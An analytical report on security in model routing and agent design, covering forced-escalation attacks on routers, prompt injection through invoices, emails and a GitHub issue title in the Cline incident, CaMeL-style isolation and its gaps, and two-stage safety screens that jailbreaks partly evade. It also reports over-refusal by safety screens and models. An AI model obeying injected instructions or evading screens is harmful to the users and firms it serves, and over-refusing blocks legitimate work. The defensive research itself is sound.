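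Shafran and colleagues tested a filter that measures how unusual a text is. It caught 97% of the queries altered with attack text for one router, and wrongly flagged 3% of ordinary queries. After they made the attack text look more ordinary, the filter caught none of the altered queries at the same setting.

Zhang and colleagues' defence, RerouteGuard, does much better. It is a small classifier that runs before the router, compares each new query with four ordinary ones, and blocks the query if a vote across those comparisons finds that it doesn't belong with them. It detected at least 99% of the attacks in every test and took 0.009 seconds per query, while the routers took between 0.04 and 8 seconds.

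RerouteGuard therefore adds negligible computation, and its main drawback is false alarms. Zhang and colleagues give the average false-alarm rate as under 2.5% in one place and under 4% in another. RerouteGuard correctly allowed 96% of about 11,400 complicated but legitimate queries, so it would have blocked about one in 25 of the queries that a router should send to the strong model.

RerouteGuard is also weaker against an attacker who knows how it works. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to both the router and the defence, between 26% and 32% of attacks succeeded, compared with 86% or more without the defence. When the attacker had access only to the scores from the router and the defence, no attacks succeeded. These attacks push queries up to a stronger model, so the results don't establish how well RerouteGuard stops downgrades. It also isn't designed to detect a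 forged invoice written in ordinary business language, which contains no strange text.

A firm also has to decide what to do with the inputs it flags. If it flagged one honest invoice in 25, that would be 400 a month. Sending those to Opus would cost only $4, but handling flagged inputs this way would help an attacker who wants to inflate the bill. Shafran and colleagues mention rejecting flagged queries or sending them all to the cheap model. Sending them to the cheap model would help a fraudster. Rejecting them would help neither attacker, but it would leave 400 suppliers waiting for payment.

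### Using up the verification budget

Forced escalation can also weaken a system's judgement indirectly, by using up the checking that other inputs need.

The more a cascade saves, the larger the factor by which an attacker can raise its cost. If every invoice escalated, the firm would pay $5 for Haiku's reading and checking and $100 for Opus. The total of $105 is seven times the normal $15, though only $5 more than having Opus read everything. At Haiku's old price, the bill would have risen from $60 to $150, a factor of 2.5.

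An outsider can't make honest suppliers' invoices escalate, but can send more messages. If someone sends 900 junk invoices that all escalate, each as long as a real one, the monthly bill rises by about $9.50, which the firm may not notice. If each is nearly 100,000 tokens long, the bill rises by about $380. A length limit would prevent most of that increase.

A cap on escalation would control the cost but create a worse problem. For systems that handle a continuous stream of requests, Wang and colleagues describe a threshold that adjusts to recent scores to keep the share of requests sent to the strong model at its target. If the firm's target is 10%, Opus handles 1,090 of 10,900 invoices. The junk takes up 900 of those places, which leaves 190 for genuine invoices, down from 1,000. The other 810 genuine invoices that would have gone to Opus are left with Haiku's answers.

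Those 810 invoices would normally have been too doubtful for the decision module to accept. In the formula, the flood raises *s* for the inputs on which *c − d* is likely to be largest. A fraudster could send the junk first and the fraudulent invoice afterwards, without having to find wording that makes the decision module accept it. None of the attack studies tested this, so how well it would work in practice is unknown.

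A firm runs out of staff time sooner than money. If its doubtful invoices go to an accountant who spends two minutes on each, 900 junk invoices take 30 hours. This complicates the argument that the amount of checking should depend on how much the input is trusted, because strangers control the volume of untrusted input and can use up whatever the firm sets aside for checking it.

Shafran and colleagues suggest limiting how often each user's queries can reach the strong model, but they note that an attacker can get around this by opening new accounts, even one for each query. Email addresses are just as easy to create. Limits also penalize honest users whose queries are difficult. A firm could give known suppliers a separate allowance that a flood of messages from unknown addresses couldn't use up, but a new supplier would still have to compete with the junk.

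Elbakoury and colleagues point out that some routers train on records of their past decisions and results, so a flood of queries can also have a lasting effect. An attacker who sends enough queries, and can see or influence which model handles them, may be able to bias the next version of the router.

Any firm with a cap also needs a rule for doubtful invoices that arrive after it reaches that cap. It can hold them until someone has time to check them, which delays payment to honest suppliers, or it can accept Haiku's answer, which is what the fraudster wants.

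## When a weak reader is safe: limits on what it can do

A forged invoice that fools Haiku costs the firm money only because a payment follows from the answer. If the model that reads hostile text can't pay, send or delete anything, how easily an attacker can fool it may not matter much. This is the most serious objection to premise 4, that the cheapest model's errors carry through to what the system says or does. If the objection is right, a cheap model with no privileges could be a good choice to read untrusted input first.

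The objection largely holds for actions, provided the reader's output reaches the rest of the system through a narrow channel. It is much weaker for information, because a reader with no tools can still report something false.

### The Dual LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), Willison proposed building an assistant from two language models and an ordinary program. The privileged model takes the user's instructions and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The program, called the controller, runs the tools and moves data between the models. A request to summarize the latest email would go as follows:

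1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1, of which it has seen only the name.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the user sees the summary.

The only model that reads the email can't delete anything, even if the email contains an instruction to delete the inbox. The privileged model doesn't see the summary either, because hostile text can make the quarantined model repeat the attack in its output. Willison allows one exception, when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list before passing it on.

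Claude Code's web reader follows only half of this design, because the main model reads the second model's answer.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. The user also reads the summary, which an attacker could use to persuade them to paste private data into the attacker's website.

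### What a captured reader can send back

Suppose Dana, a client, emails an office manager asking for her contract to be sent to a particular address. The manager tells an assistant to send the contract to the address in Dana's last email. That email also contains a forwarded newsletter in which an attacker has hidden instructions. The instructions capture the reader, meaning that the attacker now controls what it writes. How much the attacker gains depends on how the reader returns its answer.

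If the reader returns a free-text summary, it can write that Dana wants the contract and the firm's client list, and give the attacker's address as hers. The summary looks ordinary, and the main model can send files, so it may send both to the attacker. The attacker might get the main model to do anything else it is able to do in the same way.

With fixed fields, the reader has to return one email address, and one document name from a short list. A program rejects anything else, including the client list, which isn't one of the options. But the attacker's address is a valid email address, so the program accepts it. The main model might detect that it differs from Dana's usual address, if it has her earlier messages. The fields also have to be narrow, because a 200-character subject line can hold an instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner,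 Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests a strict format for coding agents that read outside documentation, with limits such as 30 characters for a function name.

When the main model handles the address by reference, it plans the whole job before any model reads the email: find the message, extract the address, and send the contract there. The extracted address goes into a variable that the main model never reads. An attacker who controls the email can't add a step or swap the document, but can still get the contract sent to the wrong address.

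| Return channel | Can the attacker add an action? | Can the attacker redirect the contract? | What might catch the false address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text summary | Possibly, anything the main model can do | Yes | Main model, program or user |
| Fixed fields | No, if the fields are narrow | Yes | Main model, program or user |
| Reference | No | Yes | Program or user |

Hiding the reader's output from the main model therefore prevents the main model from obeying a planted command, but also from noticing that the output contains false information. As with the invoices, checking only the form of the answer doesn't help. Accepting only values from a permitted list gives more protection. If the address must belong to one of the firm's contacts, the attacker can at most get the contract sent to another contact. However, Dana's request will also fail if she has just changed her address.

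### How CaMeL tracks untrusted data

Google DeepMind designed a system called CaMeL to deal with false values like this one. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted form of Python (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). An interpreter then runs the program line by line, calling tools and the quarantined model as needed.

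The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy. A policy might allow the system to send email only to trusted recipients. Dana's address came from an email, so the interpreter would block the message or ask the manager to approve it.

Labels also have to spread from one value to the next. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), an extension of CaMeL, uses four levels, listed here from most to least trusted: fixed text in the plan, details from the user's request, output from outside tools, and output from the quarantined model. A value computed from several others takes the least trusted label among them. If the assistant combines the manager's words with a phrase that the quarantined model extracted, the whole message gets the lowest label.

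CaMeLoT checks the plan before any tool runs. If a plan sends a message to an address extracted from an email, CaMeLoT could reject it before anyone pays for a model to read that email. It simplifies loops to check them, so it sometimes blocks a safe plan.

None of this depends on how capable the quarantined model is, because the interpreter sets the labels, so the design can deliberately give the riskiest text to a cheap model. The CaMeL paper, quoted by Willison, suggests using a smaller model for that role, since extracting data is probably easier than writing the plan. The smaller model could even run on the user's own computer, which would keep private documents away from the company that supplies the privileged model.

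The protection is only as good as the tracking, and researchers have found several gaps:

- **Branches in the plan.** Suppose a plan pays an invoice unless the supplier's email says the order was cancelled. The amount and account number come from the firm's own records, so their labels are clean, but the email's author decides whether the payment happens. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal treatment of this problem and concludes that labels which follow data but not branches are not enough for every plan. CaMeL has a strict mode meant to label these dependencies too.
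- **Steps that don't run.** Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, describe a program that first marks a customer as rich and changes the mark if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never labels the mark as secret. Yet anyone who sees the mark now knows something about the balance.
- **Messages between agents.** Boundary laundering, in which untrusted data ends up in another agent's instructions, gets past CaMeL too. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies switched on. A command planted in a database of job applicants survived one agent's summary, and the agent that received the summary emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

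Two agents that are each protected on their own can still form an unprotected system if the instructions they exchange can contain tool output. To prevent this, *Can CaMeLs Talk?* proposes multi-CaMeL, which splits each message that one agent sends another into a trusted instruction and a set of hidden values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains output from a tool.

### Other ways to confine a reader

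Beurer-Kellner and colleagues sort several designs, including CaMeL, into six patterns. All six follow the principle that once a model has read untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

| Pattern | Which model reads untrusted text | What hostile text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | None reads the results of actions | Nothing the model does |
| Plan, then execute | The agent, after it has fixed its list of actions | The content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
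| Map-reduce | A separate model for each document | The result for that document |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model with no tools | The text or values it returns |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | Quarantined models called by a program | The values that the program passes on |
| Context minimization | The model that turns a user's message into a query | The query, but not the later steps that no longer see the message |

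Only CaMeL, of the systems in this table, labels each value. The other patterns rely on keeping untrusted text in one place.

Map-reduce suits the invoice firm and the espresso comparison. In one example from the paper, a separate model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a hostile file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same by sending a real one. In another example, each model reads one product review and ticks fixed categories such as "easy to use", and a program adds up the ticks.

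If the shopping assistant worked this way, the seller with the hidden white text could no longer tell it which machine to recommend or make it say anything about rival machines. The seller could still get the reader to report that nobody had complained about leaks. That is a smaller harm, but it is the kind of error in premise 4, and taking away the reader's tools does not prevent it.

### What isolation costs

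CaMeL stops almost all attacks in standard tests, but it also prevents a lot of useful work. *SecureClaw* (2026) tested an adapted version of CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a competing system, completed 59. *Kairos* (2026), which presents another competitor, also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks.

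A careful user of CaMeL may get better results than those. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's task completion on AgentDojo as still high. The findings may differ because of how the tools were documented. The privileged model must write its program before seeing any tool's output, so it needs to know the output's format in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* found that the benchmark's standard tool descriptions omit the format, and that adding it was necessary for reasonable results.

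Policies separately reduce the number of tasks a system completes. Garby and colleagues report that CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off.

Many legitimate banking tasks probably need an account number from an untrusted document, just as Dana's request needs an address from an email. A strict policy blocks those tasks along with the attacks.

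Without policies, the drop in task completion is smaller, especially for strong models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* tested five models on multi-step professional tasks in which several agents worked together. Protecting each agent with CaMeL cut task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL cut it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two.

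In a separate test in the same paper, each model faced 949 attacks. The average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. But no attack worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so on this evidence alone, a firm using that model would gain nothing from isolation. Attackers who adapt to the model might do better, according to the paper.

That experiment used the same model as planner and reader, so it doesn't show whether a cheap reader is good enough. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. In their system, a planner that never sees the screen writes a complete plan for a computer task, with branches for things that might come up, and a quarantined model looks at the screen. Given five attempts at each of 60 tasks, the system solved 65.0% of them with a 7-billion-parameter quarantined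 model, 66.7% with a 32-billion-parameter one, and 68.3% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Foerster and colleagues conclude that performance depends mainly on the planner.

This supports pairing a cheap reader with a strong planner, but the 60 tasks appear to be ones the smallest model had already solved without isolation, which would inflate its results. Isolation also reduced performance with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 57% of the unprotected agent's when the system had five attempts at each task, and to 28% when it had one.

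Tasks that can't be planned in advance are harder still. Li and colleagues found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to new information. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and that include helpful instructions from outside, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. CaMeL's task completion dropped severely on these tasks. Isolation therefore suits repetitive work such as reading invoices much better than open-ended browsing.

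Newer designs may reduce the number of tasks an agent fails because of security checks. Garby and colleagues built an agent called RANDORI that tracks labels throughout and never switches its checks off. On the banking tasks, it completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without policy checks, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Its interpreter also has computer-checked proofs about how information can flow through it, which CaMeL lacks.

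### Does an attacker have to fool two models?

Another argument for a separate reader, which relies less on restricting what it can do, is that an attacker has to fool two models instead of one. Shilkov guessed that this was partly why Anthropic designed Claude Code's web reader as it did.

You can multiply the reader's failure rate by the main model's only if the failures are independent and the main model is as hard to fool with a summary as with the original page. Suppose hostile pages fool the reader 10% of the time and would fool the main model 2% of the time if it read them itself. If both conditions hold, hostile pages would fool both models 0.2% of the time, a tenth of the rate for the main model alone.

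More generally, the chance that an attack gets through both models is

*r × q*

where *r* is the reader's failure rate and *q* is the chance that the main model accepts what a fooled reader reports. If *m* is the main model's failure rate on the original pages, the pair is safer than the main model alone only when *q* is less than *m/r*. In this example, that is 20%.

For false information, *q* was about 99% in Wang and Mannby's simulated chain. At that rate, the pair would fail on 9.9% of hostile pages, about five times as often as the main model alone.

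The summary causes this by removing evidence that the main model could have used. The main model's 2% failure rate was measured on pages where it could notice hidden text or a contradiction between the sales pitch and the complaints. A summary includes these clues only if the reader mentions them, and small models rarely mentioned injections in the experiment by Khodayari and colleagues.

*q* is probably lower for commands than for falsehoods. For a command to send a file to work, it must make it into the summary, and the main model must then act on it. *q* isn't zero, as the leaked applicant data showed, though that demonstration used GPT-5.2 in every role.

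An attacker can also work on both models at once. *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), from Willison's newsletter, discusses a study in which attackers could keep adjusting their attacks to 12 published defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the adjusted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. We therefore learn little about such an attacker by multiplying two failure rates from tests with fixed attacks.

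Foerster and colleagues tried using a second model to check what the quarantined model reported about the screen. They slightly altered the pixels of an advertisement, which fooled the quarantined model and got past the checker, even when the checker was set so strictly that it raised many false alarms.

A program makes a better second check because it fails for different reasons than a model does. If a program looks up an address in the firm's contact list, no wording in the email can change the result. The attacker would have to change the list or get onto it.

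### OpenClaw's advice and the Rule of Two

OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* makes two recommendations that seem to conflict. It advises against using weaker models for untrusted inboxes or agents with tools. It also suggests having a reader with no tools, or read-only ones, summarize untrusted content for the main agent. If the reader can't take actions, it is not obvious why it should be a strong model.

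Limiting what a model can do resolves most of the conflict between using a cheap model and having it read untrusted input. An inbox agent that can send messages and open files needs to resist attacks well because it can do a lot of damage. Resistance matters less for a reader without those powers. For the same reason, OpenClaw advises people who have to use a smaller model to give it read-only tools and access to very few files.

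However, OpenClaw doesn't say that the reader can be cheap, and its warning about untrusted inboxes, taken literally, covers readers too. That caution is justified because the reader sends a free-text summary to an agent that has tools, so the reader's real privileges include whatever its summary can get that agent to do. This makes a strong reader worth paying for. If the reader can only return a category from a fixed list, a strong model adds much less security, though it may still pick the right category more often.

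A reader can also have more privileges than its user realizes. OpenClaw lets any agent message any other by default, so a user who removes a reader's other tools must also restrict which agents it can message.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea of privilege into a checklist. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
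- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, usually with a person approving its actions. Meta's example is a spam email that tells an assistant to forward the user's private messages. The developer can block the attack by letting the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, keeping private data away from it, or requiring approval before it writes to anyone new. Willison likes the rule because it covers other harmful actions as well as data theft, which was all his earlier version covered.

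Model strength isn't part of the rule. In a system with a separate reader, the reader passes because it has only the first property, processing untrustworthy input. But if the main model reads the reader's free-text summary of a hostile page, it is processing untrustworthy input too, and if it also has private data and can send messages, it has all three properties. Giving the main model a reference instead keeps the untrusted text away from it, so it can keep its private data and its ability to send messages. Narrow fields come close to doing the same.

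Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in an agent's answer. The espresso seller can still get a false summary into a system that follows the rule. A user can also defeat the rule by approving requests without reading them.

### A strong model with too much privilege

The compromise of Cline, an open-source coding tool with millions of installations, shows what can happen when a strong model with too much privilege reads untrusted text. In December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an AI agent to sort and answer problem reports on GitHub, where they develop the software. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher adnanthekhan found that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger the agent by filing a report, and that the agent could run commands and change files.

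The agent's configuration file specified Claude Opus 4.5 rather than a cheap model. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant of the three Claude models in the public competition. Working on a copy of the project, adnanthekhan put instructions in the title of a report, and the model followed them in every test attempt. An attacker could then have used ordinary weaknesses in Cline's build system to steal the credentials for publishing new versions.

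Cline removed the agent on 9 February 2026, after adnanthekhan made the problem public, but revoked the wrong credential. On 17 February, an attacker used the credential that was still active to publish an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed OpenClaw on users' computers. Cline marked that version as one to avoid about eight hours later. adnanthekhan presumes that the attacker got in through the agent, while *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an investigation of the incident, and The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic’s own Claude Code action* both state this as fact.

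Other projects had the same weakness as Cline. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's own example of such an agent let anyone trigger it, and many projects copied the example even though Anthropic's documentation described that setting as risky.

In this case, a model with a very low average failure rate failed every time on the one task that mattered, and its privileges gave an attacker a way to reach the whole project. A single case doesn't show how often strong models fail, and Anthropic's newer models resist attacks better than Opus 4.5 did.

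The agent didn't need to run commands or change files to sort reports, and adnanthekhan advised Cline to remove both abilities. Cline could have gone further by having a cheap model choose a label from a fixed list and a program apply it. The same hostile title could then, at most, have put a report in the wrong category.

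## Sending inputs to models by risk instead of difficulty

Removing privileges from the model that reads untrusted input limits the damage an attacker can do after fooling it. A system can also try to keep dangerous inputs away from easily fooled models by escalating inputs that look risky, even if they look easy. Several systems already do this.

AI developers built most risk-based routing systems to prevent misuse, where a user wants a model's help with something like a weapon or a cyberattack. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim and the attacker is whoever wrote the document the model reads. Much of the engineering applies to both problems, but the best choice of model may differ.

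### Safety screens with a cheap first stage

Anthropic screens conversations for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four versions of the screen. Each uses classifiers, models trained to label a conversation as harmful or harmless.

The first version had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Attackers got past it by telling the model to disguise its answer, for instance by calling dangerous chemicals food flavourings. The answer classifier missed these answers because it couldn't see the request. The second version used a single classifier that read the request and answer together, which took 50% more computation.

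In the third version, a smaller model reads every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. In the fourth version, the first stage is a probe, a very simple program that reads the internal activity of the model it protects.

Paid testers attacked all four versions to find weaknesses. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

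| Screen | Computation (first version = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

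The fourth version uses about a fortieth as much compute as the second. Cunningham and colleagues call it the most robust of the four, but the counts are too small to be sure. Attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts, and they would have found one or two on average if it were as vulnerable as the third version. The four versions also protected different models, which makes them harder to compare. Still, there is no sign that using less compute weakened security.

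### Why the first stage has to flag too much

The second stage sees only what the first stage flags. It can correct a false alarm, but it can't catch an attack that the first stage has let through. If the first stage flags a share *d₁* of attacks and the second stage confirms a share *d₂* of the attacks it receives, the screen stops

*d₁ × d₂*

If the first stage catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those passed to it, the screen stops about 94% of attacks. If the first stage catches only 80%, the screen stops 76%, and even a perfect second stage would raise that only to 80%.

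False alarm rates multiply in the same way, so the first stage can flag far too many harmless requests without the screen refusing many of them. For example, if the first stage flags 10% of harmless requests and the second wrongly confirms one in 200 of those, the screen refuses only 0.05% of harmless requests. In a month's trial of the fourth version on real traffic, the probe flagged 5.5% of exchanges and the whole screen would have refused 0.05%, so the probe sent about 110 exchanges to the second stage for each one that would have been refused.

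Flagging too many exchanges also adds little compute. In the third version, the small model uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the classifier behind it, and 10% of exchanges escalate. If the classifier uses 1 unit, the average exchange uses 0.33 + 10% × 1 = 0.43 units. The small model accounts for 77% of that because it reads every exchange. Doubling the share that escalates would raise the total by less than a quarter.

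The third version costs 5.4 times less than the second, but not all of that saving came from having two stages. A more efficient second-stage classifier accounts for a factor of three, while adding the first stage and other engineering improvements together contributed a factor of about 1.8.

A cost-saving cascade has the same structure as a safety screen, but it escalates the answers it is least confident in, while a safety screen escalates the conversations that look most dangerous. Neither would escalate a well-forged invoice, which is easy to read and mentions nothing dangerous.

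### A cheap check on the strong model's own activity

Based on the calculation above, a cheap first stage seems risky because a cheap model will probably miss more attacks, but a probe avoids much of this problem.

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations, which encode what the model has computed about the text so far. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Developers find the weights by training the probe on labelled examples.

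The probe uses activations that the protected model computes anyway, so it adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The probe builds on the strong model's processing of the text, while a small classifier relies on its own limited abilities. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 let through about 1.4% of the harmful ones. It did better than the smallest separate classifier and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5, with all three set to refuse the same share of ordinary conversations, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often.

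The probe also made different mistakes from separate classifiers. Its scores agreed less with a classifier's scores than two classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and averaging the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. The fourth version scores escalated exchanges with a weighted average of 55% probe and 45% classifier.

Probes are less useful when a small model reads the untrusted input, because they make checking cheap only where the strong model already reads the text. In Claude Code's default setup, the main model never reads most web pages, so only the small model's activations are available. The firm with 10,000 invoices would still pay $100 for Opus to read them before a probe on Opus could check anything. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a commercial model don't have.

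### How the screen in Fable 5 held up

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Their shared system card describes a screen for cyberattacks with the same two stages, a probe that checks everything and a classifier that checks what the probe flags.

The screen flagged 407 of 410 runs (99.3%) on a benchmark in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Nobody had tried to disguise these tasks. The flag came after 27 turns on average, so the model had often done some work by then.

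Attackers who adapt are harder to stop. Anthropic built an automated attacker that could split a task into innocent-looking pieces and go back a step when the screen blocked it. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of the test tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 with their usual safeguards. Within a few hours, the UK AI Security Institute found a way to get answers to single harmful questions. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one.

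In a public competition on a near-copy of the screen, only two of about 100,000 attempts succeeded, both on simpler tasks. Anthropic notes that contestants couldn't fully automate their attacks or rewind a conversation after a block. The automated attacker could rewind, which may partly explain why it did better.

The screen's main drawback is false alarms. Anthropic (2026) put coverage ahead of precision so that it could launch Fable sooner. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* still tells people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect frequent interruptions, and doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research. Users probably tolerate the false alarms better because another model still answers most flagged requests.

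### SafeRoute escalates on difficulty

A safety system can also choose its checker by difficulty. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that chooses between a small and a large guard, which are models that label prompts and answers as harmful or safe. The small guard was the 1-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard, and the large guard was the 8-billion-parameter version of either Llama Guard or IBM's Granite Guardian.

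Lee and colleagues trained the router to escalate an input only when the small guard would label it incorrectly and the large guard would label it correctly. One example is a question about how to dispose of a body in the video game *Hitman*, which the small guard labelled harmful and the large one correctly labelled safe. An openly murderous request would stay with the small guard if that guard labelled it harmful, and so would a disguised request that both guards mislabelled as safe.

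The table shows the results on 1,699 prompts, of which 754 were harmful.

| Guard | Harmful prompts caught | Flags that were correct | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 1B alone | 69.0% | 82.4% | 11 seconds |
| Llama Guard 8B alone | 65.3% | 93.2% | 51 seconds |
| SafeRoute with Llama Guard 8B | 68.2% | 92.6% | 25 seconds |
| Granite Guardian 8B alone | 92.2% | 76.5% | 52 seconds |
| SafeRoute with Granite Guardian 8B | 87.0% | 85.0% | 27 seconds |

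On four of the six test sets, the larger Llama Guard caught fewer harmful prompts than the smaller one. It also raised fewer false alarms, which improved its score on the usual combined measure. Replacing the smaller guard with the larger one would therefore have been a poor way to stop more attacks, and the larger guard took more than four times as long to run.

Adding SafeRoute to Granite Guardian halved its running time and cut its false alarms from about 214 to 116, but let through 39 more harmful prompts. The router's training gives equal weight to correcting a missed attack and correcting a false alarm. Equal weighting suits a chat service better than a system where one missed attack can send a payment to a thief.

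SafeRoute has one advantage over Anthropic's screen, which is that its large guard can overturn a mistaken "safe" verdict from the small one. But the router first has to detect that the small guard is likely to be wrong, using only the small guard's activations. Lee and colleagues also tried giving the router activations from the large guard. This made the router more accurate but the system slower than using the large guard for everything.

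### Choosing a model for security as well as usefulness

A router can also take security into account when it picks a model. *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents one such router, SCRouter. It chooses among 12 open models, with 0.8 to 70 billion parameters, and 12 settings for answer length.

They tested the models on 38,869 queries. Just over half were ordinary tasks such as maths problems. The rest tested whether a model would refuse harmful requests, keep private information secret, avoid bias or resist hostile instructions.

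The most useful models weren't the most secure. Foundation-Sec-8B, a model that Cisco specialized for security, ranked first of the 12 for security and ninth for usefulness. Qwen3.5-27B, more than three times as large, ranked fourth for usefulness and ninth for security. The best limit on answer length also differed between usefulness and security. One model solved 79% of ordinary tasks when it could write about 4,000 tokens, but was most secure with a limit of 120. A short limit leaves room for a refusal but less room to say something harmful.

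SCRouter therefore predicts usefulness and security separately and combines them:

*(1 − w) × predicted usefulness + w × predicted security*

It then balances the result against cost, as other routers do. The weight *w* is the probability that the query is a security query, which a simple classifier estimates from an embedding of the query's text.

Suppose models A and B cost the same. A scores 0.8 for usefulness and 0.5 for security, while B scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.1, A's combined score is 0.77 and B's is 0.63, so A gets the query. If *w* is 1, A's combined score is 0.5 and B's is 0.9, so B gets it. The choice changes from A to B when *w* rises above one third.

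The main test gives a router 0 for doing no better than random choice and 100 for always making the ideal choice, averaged over a range of costs. SCRouter scored 60.9, and the best rival scored 48.0. Most of the improvement came from the security queries, where SCRouter scored 72.0 and the rival scored 39.1. On ordinary tasks, they scored 52.9 and 49.4. With the same value of *w* for every query, SCRouter's overall score fell to 54.0.

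This is good evidence that a router should treat security as a separate goal, but weaker evidence about untrusted documents. Only 1,500 of the queries, about 4%, came from the set of jailbreaks and prompt injections. Some of the other "security" queries involve quite different tasks, such as predicting a person's income without bias.

A bigger problem is that *w* depends on what the text says, not where it came from. A forged invoice in ordinary business language would probably get a low *w* and go to model A in the example above, while a trusted colleague's report about hacking might get a high *w*. An attacker who writes part of the query can also try to make it look ordinary. Zhang, Huang and colleagues didn't test this, but even without an attacker, the classifier recognized only 74.2% of security queries from new sources, compared with 99.6% from sources like those in its training data.

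An application often knows whether text came from outside, so it could set *w* itself. Giving every outside document a *w* of 1 would go too far, because a model can score well on security by refusing too much, and a model that won't process legitimate invoices is no use to the firm. Bhatti and Vaddina found that the least harmful of 44 chat models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

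### What happens when the attacks change

SCRouter's trouble with new sources is part of a wider problem. Bhatti and Vaddina tested routers designed to predict which model is least likely to give a harmful response to a request. Their main test used answers from 44 models to 393 requests in seven categories.

When the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests, the router beat the best single model chosen with hindsight, reducing harm by 1.5 to 3.6 percentage points. When the categories were new, its predictions got much worse (the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.65), and it never beat that model.

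Bhatti and Vaddina also compared the router with a single model chosen from the training data, because in practice nobody can choose a model with hindsight. In most comparisons there was no difference, because the router sent every request to that model. The router has a setting that balances its prediction for each request against each model's average record. On new categories, tuning usually set it to use only the averages.

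On average the router was still ahead by 0.7 to 3.1 points, but almost all of that lead came from picking a better single model, and the individual requests hardly affected its choice. These figures come from the dataset where changing the categories mattered most. The effect was small or uncertain in the other six safety datasets examined.

SCRouter's published scores don't show whether it has the same weakness. On new sources, it scored 48.1, against 27.7 for the best rival router. But the main comparison covers random choice, an ideal choice and other routers, not the simplest alternative, which is to pick one model in advance for all outside input.

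Choosing the model well before the injection arrives gains at most two points on AgentDojo, partly because the best model allowed harm in only about 0.2% of the cases compared. Adding a defence made a much larger difference. For GPT-4o, the strongest defence cut harm from 47.7% to 6.8%.

Cascades also helped little. Bhatti and Vaddina examined 96 of them and found 16 that allowed less harm than the best alternative at the same planned budget, by at most half a percentage point. Six of those 16 ended up costing more. Thirteen stayed as useful as the alternative, and in 12 of those the saving came from using the cheap model. Escalation made a real difference in only one, where it cut harm by 5.7 points.

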